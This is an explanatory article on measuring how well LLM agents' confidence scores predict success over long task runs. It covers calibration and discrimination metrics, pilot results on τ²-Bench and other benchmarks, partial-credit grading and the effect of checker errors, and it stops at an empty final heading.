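# Measuring the quality of uncertainty estimates over long agent trajectories

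## Agents, confidence scores and how such scores are judged

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task. The model writes a command, other software runs it, the result is added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The commands may search the web, run code, edit files, query a database or send a message to a person. A simple task takes a few cycles, while a large programming job can take hundreds.

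*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need an estimate of their own chance of failure because they can make costly bookings, alter databases and run commands that nobody can undo. The estimate is usually a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely a step or the whole attempt is to be right. Anyone who plans to act on that score, for instance by stopping every attempt that falls below 20%, first has to check whether it can be trusted.

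### One run, step by step

Airline booking is a common test bed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets database tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the policy allows one tool call at a time and requires the agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The tools include `get_user_details`, `search_direct_flight` and `book_reservation` (*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, 2026).

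Suppose a customer wants a morning flight from New York to Seattle. At step 1 the agent asks for a user ID and a travel date, and the customer supplies them. At step 2 it calls `get_user_details` and receives a profile with a saved credit card. At step 3 it calls `search_direct_flight` and gets two flights, one in the morning. At step 4 it sends the customer the flight, the price and the card it plans to charge, and the customer agrees. At step 5 it calls `book_reservation`, and the database returns a confirmation.

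A *step* is one action by the agent and the observation that follows it. The record of all five steps is the *trajectory*, or *run*. A *prefix* is the part of the run up to some step. After the search, the prefix holds three actions and three observations, and the booking could still succeed or fail.

When the conversation ends, the run receives an *outcome label*. In *τ-bench*, a program checks that the final database matches the one correct end state and that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. The label is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. This rule is quick but a little crude. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still gets a 1 if it books the right flight without waiting for the customer's confirmation, even though this breaks the policy.

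The same agent can get different labels on the same task, because both the agent and the simulated customer choose their words partly at random. In the 2024 experiments, the model GPT-4o solved about 61% of shop-assistant tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task eight times out of eight averaged about 25%. If the model either always or never solved each task, the two figures would be equal. Some tasks therefore have a success probability between 0 and 1, which a confidence score can estimate well or badly.

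### Where confidence scores come from

Most scores draw on one of four signals.

- **Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every token (word or fragment of a word) it writes, and averaging these over a step or a run gives a score at no extra cost, though many of the strongest commercial models do not reveal them.
- **Agreement among repeated samples.** The model answers the same input several times and the score is the share of samples that agree, or, as Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, compute it, the total probability of all the answers that mean the same thing.
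- **The agent's own stated probability.** Someone asks the agent how likely it is to succeed and takes the figure it gives, which works with any model and costs almost nothing.
- **Probes on internal activations.** A small classifier, trained on finished runs, predicts the outcome from the numbers that the network computes internally while it works.

Each of these methods gets harder to use when the model acts instead of answering. Sampling a fifty-step run ten times means repeating the whole run ten times. Agreement between actions is also hard to define. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may return different results if the environment has changed in between. Probes don't require repeated runs, but they need access to the model's internal activations.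 *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cuts each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns, replays the prefix, and fits a linear classifier to a chosen layer's 2,048 activations at the last token. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses similar probes to decide whether a run in progress is worth finishing.

Raw confidence scores from different methods measure different things. An average token probability measures how predictable the text was, not the chance that a booking succeeds. Agreement among five samples changes in steps of 20 percentage points. For reasons like these, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates stated confidence and sample agreement only by how well they rank answers, not by their numerical values. Whether this is a fair test depends on how the score will be used.

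### Calibration and discrimination

Write $c$ for the confidence score of a run and $Y$ for its outcome label. A score is *calibrated* if stated probabilities match observed frequencies:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the score takes.}$$

When a score is *calibrated*, 70% of the runs with a forecast of 70% succeed. *Discrimination* is a score's ability to rank successes above failures. A score can have either property without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give a simple example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers.

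The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Take $N$ runs with scores $c_i$ and labels $y_i$, and sort the scores into $M$ bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ runs with mean confidence $\bar c_m$ and success rate $\bar y_m$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_m-\bar c_m\bigr| .$$

The best possible ECE is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a forecaster can push ECE towards zero by giving the overall success rate every time, and that the result changes with the choice of bins. ECE is also biased when there are few runs. They add that ECE needs only one score and one label per example, yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

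The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster that gives 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25. Suppose a run has a true success chance $q$ and the forecaster reports $c$. The expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

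Only $(c-q)^2$ depends on the report, and it is zero when $c=q$. The forecaster therefore does best, on average, by reporting the true probability. This property defines a *proper scoring rule*, and ECE lacks it.

The same algebra splits the Brier score in two. Group together all runs that received the same forecast $c_k$, let $w_k$ be their share of the total and $q_k$ their success rate. Then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)}_{\text{mixing of outcomes}} .$$

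The calibration part is zero when every forecast matches the success rate of its group. The mixing part is zero when each group contains only successes or only failures, and it grows as groups get closer to equal numbers of each. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applies this two-part split to robots that predict whether they will complete a task.

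A supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to judge images of blood cells, takes the derivation one line further. Write $s$ for the overall success rate. Then

$$\text{mixing of outcomes}=s(1-s)-\sum_k w_k(q_k-s)^2 .$$

The quantity $s(1-s)$ depends only on how often the agent succeeds. The sum subtracted from it, known as *resolution*, measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the average. Because $s(1-s)$ varies between benchmarks, a Brier score means little without the agent's success rate. A forecaster that always gives the success rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 on a benchmark where the agent succeeds half the time and 0.09 on one where it succeeds 90% of the time.

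For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one success and one failure at random, with scores $c^+$ and $c^-$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^+>c^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(c^+=c^-),$$

where a tie earns half credit. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, stretching or squeezing the whole scale leaves AUROC where it was. As for typical values, Yona and colleagues find that published figures for factual question answering cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Oh and colleagues tried token probabilities and stated confidence on the shop and telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*, with two models, and got values from 0.47 to 0.69. The tasks and models differ, so the two ranges do not make a controlled comparison, but several of the agent figures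 are hard to tell from coin-flipping.

The *risk-coverage curve* describes what happens when someone uses the ranking. Let a system accept only the runs whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and pass the others to a person. *Coverage* is the share it accepts, and *selective risk* is the failure rate among those:

$$\phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau], \qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]} .$$

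Lowering the confidence threshold $\tau$ from 1 to 0 traces the risk–coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good curve, because a good curve depends on giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

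A confidence score that ranks answers only moderately well can force a model to withhold many correct ones to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at 0.95 and above.

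### Ten runs and two forecasters

Of ten runs, five succeed and five fail. Forecaster A gives every run a confidence score of 0.5. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to each run that later succeeds and 0.6 to each that later fails.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on the five successes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Forecast on the five failures | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ECE | **0** | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | **0.185** |
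| of which calibration | 0 | 0.185 |
| of which mixing of outcomes | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | **1** |
| AURC | 0.5 | **0.18** |

A's forecasts all fall in one bin, with mean confidence 0.5 and success rate 0.5, so the ECE is zero. B's fall in two. The runs at 0.9 all succeeded, a gap of 0.1, and the runs at 0.6 all failed, a gap of 0.6; half of each gives 0.35. B's Brier score is half of $0.1^2$ plus half of $0.6^2$, which is 0.185. In every pairing of a success with a failure, B has the success higher and A has a tie. (For the AURC of forecaster A, the figure assumes that ties break at random.)

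A is perfect by ECE but no better than chance by AUROC, while B is perfect by AUROC but poor by ECE. The two Brier rows in the middle of the table show why. A's entire Brier score comes from mixing successes and failures in the same group. B separates them completely but assigns them the wrong confidence scores, so its entire Brier score comes from calibration error.

B's fault is easier to repair than A's. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.6 with 0 would make B perfect on every measure. No such relabelling can help A, because it gives the same forecast for runs that will succeed and runs that will fail. This is a good argument for caring about discrimination first, but it is limited because somebody has to learn the correction from earlier runs, and the correction has to hold on new ones. Until then, anyone who takes B's scores literally will misjudge the chance of success. An airline that approves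 any booking with a stated chance above one half would approve all ten of B's runs, including the five failures. With a threshold of 0.75, it would approve only the five successes.

A better ranking does not guarantee a better Brier score. If B's forecasts are raised to 0.99 on successes and 0.9 on failures, its AUROC is still 1, but its Brier score rises to 0.405, much worse than A's 0.25. The Brier score gives fixed weights to poor calibration and poor separation, so a large enough calibration error outweighs perfect separation.

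B's ECE of 0.35 also depends on the choice of bins. With two bins split at 0.5, all ten of B's forecasts fall in the upper bin, where mean confidence is 0.75 and the success rate is 0.5. The ECE drops to 0.25, although the forecasts are the same. This equals B's *signed gap*, the mean stated probability minus the observed success rate. The gap is positive, so B was overconfident overall, even though it was slightly underconfident on the runs that succeeded.

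### What changes on a long run

In the ten-run example, each run has one forecast and one outcome, but an agent can make many forecasts per run. In the Seattle booking, it could state its chance of success after each of the five steps, and all five forecasts would be scored against the same label. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues score forecasts this way, comparing the prediction at each prefix with the result at the end of the run. But the five forecasts are not separate tests, because if the agent is confident throughout and the booking fails, all five are wrong for the same reason. Ten runs of fifty steps yield 500 forecasts but only ten outcomes, and scores for a whole sequence of forecasts have to account for this.

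Correctness labels can also take longer to assign to an agent's steps. A grader can mark the answer to a factual question at once, but can't mark the flight search at step 3 until it is clear what the agent did with the results, and perhaps not even then. Lin and colleagues point out that ECE and AUROC require a correctness label for every prediction, and that steps in the middle of a run often have no unambiguous label. An evaluator can label every step with the final outcome, which tests whether confidence predicts the success of the run, or define correctness for a single step, which tests whether confidence predicts that the step is correct.

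The steps in a run also depend on one another, so multiplying their individual chances of success doesn't give the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues calculate that if steps were independent, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each one right would complete 10 steps about 90% of the time, 50 steps 61% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. In a real run, if the agent writes down the wrong travel date at step 1, the run fails even if the search, summary and booking are each carried out faultlessly. But the agent can repeat a search that failed because the database was busy, and lose nothing. Uncertainty about an action may even have no bearing on the outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot arm moving with nothing in its grip. If the human demonstrations it learned from opened and closed the gripper at random, the robot's probabilities for that action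 will show great uncertainty, even though the action doesn't affect whether the task succeeds.

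## Why so few methods have been tested on long tasks

Most benchmarks for agents record only whether the whole task succeeded. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks published between February 2023 and February 2026. Thirty score the agent only at the end of the run, including some of the best-known, such as SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, and τ-bench, which includes airline customer service. Another ten also score milestones along the way. Only four score every step, including API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, and Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites. The survey is small and doesn't claim to be complete, but a few missed benchmarks would hardly change these proportions.

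One reason is that long runs take a lot of work to label. Runs can easily exceed a hundred steps, so labelling every step in a hundred runs could take more than 10,000 judgements, compared with a hundred judgements for a hundred factual questions. Annotators also have to learn the task, and Oh and colleagues estimate that a person may need a couple of hours to understand its rules. A strong language model can replace the human annotator, but running one over long tasks costs more than many researchers can afford.

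It is also hard to find a suitable agent. Most leading commercial models don't consistently provide token probabilities, and the small open models that Oh and colleagues could run on their own hardware were too weak to get meaningful results on *τ²-Bench*. Testing whether a score distinguishes success from failure requires an agent that produces enough of both.

### A pilot with two models

Oh and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, and ran each once on 114 shop tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, a customer's phone has a fault, such as lost mobile data, and the agent helps to fix it. Two of the scores they tried come from token probabilities. One is the average likelihood of the tokens the agent wrote, and the other is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many alternatives. To get stated confidence, they asked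 the agent at each step how likely its current response or action was to be correct. They averaged each score over the run and measured how well it predicted the final outcome. The counts of successes and failures below are calculated from the success rates they report.

| Agent and domain | Successes / failures | AUROC, token likelihood | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
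| GPT-4.1, shop | 58 / 56 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 59 / 55 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, shop | 51 / 63 | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 110 / 4 | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The scores had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. The fairly good figures in the last row are based on only four failures, so moving one failed run from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.25.

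The pilot ran each task only once, so it also can't show whether a score identified bad attempts or just hard tasks. The prompt was about the current action, but the label described the whole task. An agent may be right to be confident in a database search even if the run later fails for another reason, yet this test penalizes that confidence.

Averaging uncertainty over each run may also have hidden some of the signal. On telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so treating falling uncertainty as a good sign would have been misleading.

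### Methods built for single answers

In a larger comparison, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) took methods that work on single answers and applied them to whole runs by five models: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were 200 multi-turn problems from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests the use of software tools, and 50 airline, 114 shop and 114 telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench*. Each agent did each task once without random sampling, and this run supplied the outcome label. Three more runs with sampling measured how consistent the agent was.

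They compared three families of uncertainty estimates: token probabilities, self-assessment, and agreement among repeated runs. For self-assessment, the model read the transcript up to its own last action and judged whether the task had succeeded. They measured agreement by comparing the kinds of action taken or the closing messages, or by asking another model whether two runs reached the same result.

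| Method | Extra runs per task | Mean of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the result, judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 |
| Agreement on the closing message | 3 | 0.603 |

These means overstate how well the methods would perform in practice. Where a method has several variants, the table uses whichever did best for each model and task set, a choice nobody could make in advance. For token probabilities on the three *τ²-Bench* domains, choosing the best variant afterwards gives a mean of 0.62, while using the best single variant throughout gives 0.53, close to chance.

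Self-assessment and agreement on actions therefore transferred best, but neither transferred to every setting. One form of self-assessment uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether the run succeeded. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 across all five models on BFCL, but from 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Judged agreement reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks and fell to 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks. gpt-4o-mini solved only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs, and two runs that fail in the same way look like agreement.

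Token probabilities yield one value per step of a run, so researchers have to reduce these values to one number, which isn't necessary for a single answer. Bouchard and Chauhan tried the first step, the last, the average, the minimum, and averages weighted towards the beginning or the end. One of their scores multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an action. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging this score over the steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first step gave 0.228, which means the ranking was largely reversed.

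The best rule in one domain could be among the worst in another. With gpt-4o-mini and a score adjusted for action length, taking the least confident step gave 0.72 on shop tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 came out below 0.5. A reversed signal is established for only 21 of these, whose 95% intervals were entirely below 0.5. The other 70 are compatible with no signal.

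SAUP, a method designed for agents and published in 2025, weights each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation. Bouchard and Chauhan built several controls along these lines, but they did no better, and the best averaged 0.434 on the *τ²-Bench* domains. Bouchard and Chauhan don't count this as evidence against SAUP itself, which they couldn't run faithfully. It needs the agent's thoughts, actions and observations as separate records, and its trained version needs labels for the agent's situation at each step, which these benchmarks lack. Lin and colleagues left SAUP and two related methods out of their own experiments for similar reasons. The shortage of detailed data keeps some methods designed for agents out of the comparisons that would show whether they work.

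Individual results are imprecise because the samples are small. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and task set, the rarer outcome occurred fewer than 20 times, and the 95% intervals typically extend 0.17 either side of the estimate, compared with about 0.10 in the others. Bouchard and Chauhan computed the scores in both tables from completed runs, so a good AUROC doesn't show that a warning would have come in time to help. In a side experiment on airline tasks, they froze the transcript and resampled only gpt-4o-mini's next action, which is closer to what a live monitor could do, and the AUROC was at most 0.588.

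### Small test environments

Researchers who need reliable outcome labels tend to choose tasks that a program can grade. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, chose three coding environments for this reason: 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 short Python problems. Their agents used open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters.

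Their main method is a probe. It takes the model's internal activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to predict the outcome. A second method uses 28 measurements of how the activations change during the run. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine pairings of model and environment, while a baseline using average token probability ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The probe also beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a classifier trained on patterns in the token probabilities, in eight of the nine pairings.

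Reporting calibration alone would have hidden the probe's advantage. For the DeepSeek model on Python problems, the probe had a much higher AUROC than the token-probability baseline (0.78 versus 0.52) but a worse ECE (0.040 versus 0.002).

This is good evidence that activations carry information about success that token probabilities don't, at least in short coding tasks. It is weak evidence about long tasks, because no run could last more than ten turns. Mammen and colleagues also trained and tested each probe on the same model and environment, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on database queries would work on anything else. They propose the probe as a live monitor, but the version they tested averages over the actions of a finished run.

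### Which labels a test needs

Lin and colleagues argue that missing step labels are less of an obstacle than researchers often assume. When an agent forecasts whether the whole task will succeed, as in the five forecasts of the Seattle booking, the outcome label is enough to score every forecast. Nobody has to decide whether the search at step 3 was correct.

To show that methods can be tested on long tasks, researchers had an agent answer 300 questions by looking up articles, and asked it at every step for the probability that its final answer would be right. This added one line of output per step and produced 954 forecasts, which the researchers scored against the 300 outcomes.

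The same approach works on harder tasks. BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, is one of the 30 benchmarks in the survey with a verdict only at the end. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents reported their confidence with each tool call on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The final outcomes were enough to show that confidence predicted failure poorly early in the run and much better near the end.

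*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives another argument for outcome labels. A long task usually has many valid solutions, so several actions may be acceptable at the same step, and "the correct step" is then poorly defined. Hathidara trained agents to predict their own success by labelling every step with the outcome of its run. The test environments were again small: two sets of text-based games and a simulated web shop. Most of the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model.

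Step labels are still necessary for testing an agent's confidence in a single action and for finding the step where a run went wrong. Lin and colleagues add a third use, which is estimating the chance of success from one particular prefix. If that chance is $q$, a single run from the prefix yields a 0 or a 1 with variance $q(1-q)$, which says very little about $q$. Late in a long task, the exact prefix may never occur again. The remedy is to continue the same agent $k$ times from that point and use the share of successes, whose standard error is

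$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{k}} .$$

When $q$ is 0.5, it takes 25 continuations to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

Oh and colleagues would probably not be satisfied with outcomes alone, although their own pilot used only final outcomes. They object that predicting eventual failure reduces a long piece of problem-solving to one judgement, and they want tests that also give credit for recognising an ambiguous request or a step with several good options. This is a reasonable aim for diagnosing an agent, but Lin and colleagues have the better case when someone only wants to know whether to let a run continue, because that decision depends on the forecast of the outcome.

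### The missing collection of runs

On this view, researchers lack a large public set of complete runs, collected under one protocol across many kinds of task. Lin and colleagues found no such set among the papers they gathered up to 9 July 2026. Most benchmarks come with average scores but not the runs behind them, and the existing studies of agent reliability use different protocols. Oh and colleagues have published data from their pilot, and Lin and colleagues have published their runs, but each dataset covers only a few kinds of task.

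The two studies on *τ²-Bench* show why a common protocol matters. Oh and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.65 for average token likelihood on the telecom tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan applied a nearly identical score to the same 114 tasks and got between 0.34 and 0.53. They used different agents and a different model to play the customer, and they counted only the tokens of the action itself. The published figures don't show which of these differences eliminated or reversed the weak signal.

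A brief search of preprints in early December 2026 found no release that fits the description, though one may exist. The closest candidate comes from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, a study of the apparent personalities of AI agents. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 publicly available runs from 21 benchmarks, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). They converted the runs to a single file format and attached information about the task and outcome.

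A shared format is useful, but the runs weren't collected under a shared protocol. They come from leaderboard entries, volunteers and independent reproductions, and some have no recorded outcome. For their own analysis, Zhao and colleagues drew a sample of 27,803 runs and balanced successes against failures where they could. That changes the success rate, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look miscalibrated on the sample. A researcher could still take the full collection, cut each run at chosen steps and ask a model to forecast the result. But researchers can't recover a closed model's original token probabilities or activations from the transcript alone, so methods that depend on them would need new runs.

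## Deciding whether a partly completed task counts as a success

Outcome labels are enough to score a forecast of success, but the test is only as good as the rule for what counts as success. On a long task, an agent can do most of the work and still leave something out. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a set of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. If it had forecast a 55% chance of success before every task, that figure would have nearly matched the share of credit it earned but exceeded its completion rate by 34 points.

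### Four ways to grade a run

The strictest rule counts only fully completed tasks as successes. According to the pass rules collected in *AgentTime* (2026), an AppWorld run succeeds only if every test of the final state passes. OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and TUA-Bench, which are also on the list, calculate a partial score but count only a perfect one as success. YC-Bench has no pass rule. Its result is the final funds of a company that starts with $200,000, so anyone who wants a binary outcome has to define a pass rule.

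A second approach counts milestones. *AgentBoard* (2024) was an early example. It splits a goal into $K$ subgoals and checks each state $s_i$ of the environment against each subgoal $g_k$, with $f=1$ for a match and 0 otherwise. The progress rate at step $t$ is the best match so far:

$$r_t=\max_{i\le t}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i,g_k).$$

If a task's score is the maximum progress reached at any step, an agent that reaches a subgoal and then undoes it keeps the credit. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this by checking only the final state, against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

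*TheAgentCompany* (2024), whose tasks imitate office work, gives half the credit for points earned and holds back the other half for full completion:

$$S_{\text{partial}}=0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}},$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 for a complete task and 0 otherwise.

Even a simple share of completed milestones depends on what one counts. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather and present information from the web, reports a success rate and three partial scores. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and the agent passes the only check in the first and six of the nine checks in the second. The success rate for the task is 0. The partial scores are 0.5 for the share of checkpoints completed, 0.83 for the average of the two checkpoints' pass rates, and 0.7 for the share of all ten checks passed.

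A weighted rubric counts some requirements more than others. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software specifications, gives each criterion nine verdicts. A verdict is worth 1 if the work satisfies the criterion, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise, and the criterion's score is the median of the nine. The task score is a weighted mean of the criterion scores, with weights from 1 to 3, and ranges from −1 to 1. Because the score can be negative, an evaluator has to decide what negative values mean before reading it as a probability.

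The last option is a judge, human or model, who reads the run and gives a verdict. Judges are useful for questions no program can check, such as whether an email suits the occasion. OSWorld 2.0 uses a model for such questions, but breaks them into yes-or-no checks and limits them to about 12% of the total score.

### One agent, five correct forecasts

The Seattle booking has five milestones: finding the customer's profile, finding the morning flight, quoting the price, getting the customer's agreement and making the reservation. Suppose an agent always completes the first four but never makes the reservation. A forecaster who knows this should still give a different number for each label.

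| Label | Correct forecast |
|---|---|
| All five milestones | 0 |
| TheAgentCompany's formula, with equal points | 0.4 |
| Weighted share, with weight 3 for the reservation and 1 for each other milestone | 0.57 |
| Share of milestones | 0.8 |
| At least 80% of milestones | 1 |

A researcher who asks an agent "how likely are you to succeed?" and scores the answer against the share of milestones completed is testing both whether the agent can predict its results and whether it guessed the grading rule.

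The choice of success label also affects comparisons between agents. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). A forecaster that gave GPT-5.5 the better chance of success would be right if the label gives partial credit but wrong if it counts only completed tasks.

### Scoring a forecast of partial credit

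The Brier score extends easily to partial credit. Let $G$ be the credit a run earns, between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$. If the forecaster reports $c$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(c-G)^2\big]=(c-\mu)^2+\operatorname{Var}(G).$$

As with a 0 or 1 outcome, the best report is the mean, which here is the expected credit. But very different agents can have the same expected credit. The agent that never makes the reservation has an expected credit of 0.8, and so does one that completes all five milestones in 80% of runs and none in the rest, though an airline would much prefer the second.

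To tell them apart, ask for one probability per threshold: the chance of reaching at least one milestone, at least two, and so on up to five. For the first agent the correct answers are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. For the second they are 0.8 every time. Each answer concerns an event that either happens or doesn't, so each gets its own Brier score, and the sum is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(q_j-\mathbf 1[G\ge j/5]\big)^2,$$

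where $q_j$ is the stated chance of reaching at least $j$ milestones. Statisticians call this the ranked probability score. It is a proper scoring rule for the whole distribution of results. The mean is still available too, because the average of the five probabilities equals the expected credit.

TheAgentCompany's score is harder to forecast usefully because very different agents can have the same expected score. An agent that always completes four of five milestones has an expected score of 0.4, but so does one that finishes 40% of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest. Combining milestone progress and full completion may be reasonable for comparing agents, but it is better to forecast them separately.

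If the test needs a single 0 or 1 for each run, researchers can set a threshold for partial completion. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counts a run as successful when the share of subgoals it completes reaches a chosen value, and a value of 1 requires all of them. Researchers have to choose this threshold before looking at the results. Raising it lowers the success rate from 100% to the rate of full completion, so an overconfident forecaster's average forecast will usually roughly match the success rate at some threshold. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to score runs cut off by a step budget.

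### What checker errors do to calibration

Suppose the definition of success is settled, but the program or person applying it makes mistakes. Let $a$ be the share of failed runs that the checker wrongly passes, and $b$ the share of successful runs that it wrongly fails. Among runs with a true success rate $p$, the checker passes a share $1-b$ of the successes and a share $a$ of the failures, so the observed rate is

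$$p'=(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)\,p .$$

Suppose a checker passes a fraction $a=0.1$ of failed runs and rejects a fraction $b=0.2$ of successful ones. Runs that succeed 90% of the time then pass only 73% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.9 looks 17 points overconfident. Runs that succeed 10% of the time pass 17% of the time, so a correct forecast of 0.1 looks 7 points underconfident. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is $p=a/(a+b)$, which is one third here. A strict checker makes most forecasts look overconfident, and a lenient one makes most look underconfident.

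Recalibrating on the same labels hides the problem. A forecaster that learns to output 0.73 instead of 0.9 will have an ECE near zero, but it will be predicting the checker's verdict and will understate the customer's chance of getting a seat.

The checker's mistakes also distort measured discrimination. If half the runs truly succeed and the mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, 89% of the runs that pass are real successes, as are 18% of those that fail. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by the difference between these shares, about 0.71, so a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. If the mistakes do depend on the score, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low. For example, a checker that rejects unusual but correct solutions would make the score look better than it is if the agent was also unsure about them.

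When $a$ and $b$ are known, solving the formula for $p$ gives $p=(p'-a)/(1-a-b)$. Estimates of $a$ and $b$ are starting to appear. The company Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, ran ten model configurations three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch (a proposed change to the code) solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the tests of SWE-Bench Pro accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. If a forecaster correctly predicted a success rate of 0.9, the observed rate would be 0.69 on SWE-Bench Pro, making the forecaster look badly overconfident, and 0.89 on DeepSWE, where the forecast would look nearly perfect.

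These rates can vary with the agent, even if the tests stay the same. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. The two findings are compatible if real agents seldom fail in that way. But a new agent may do so more often, which would raise $a$.

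### What audits have found

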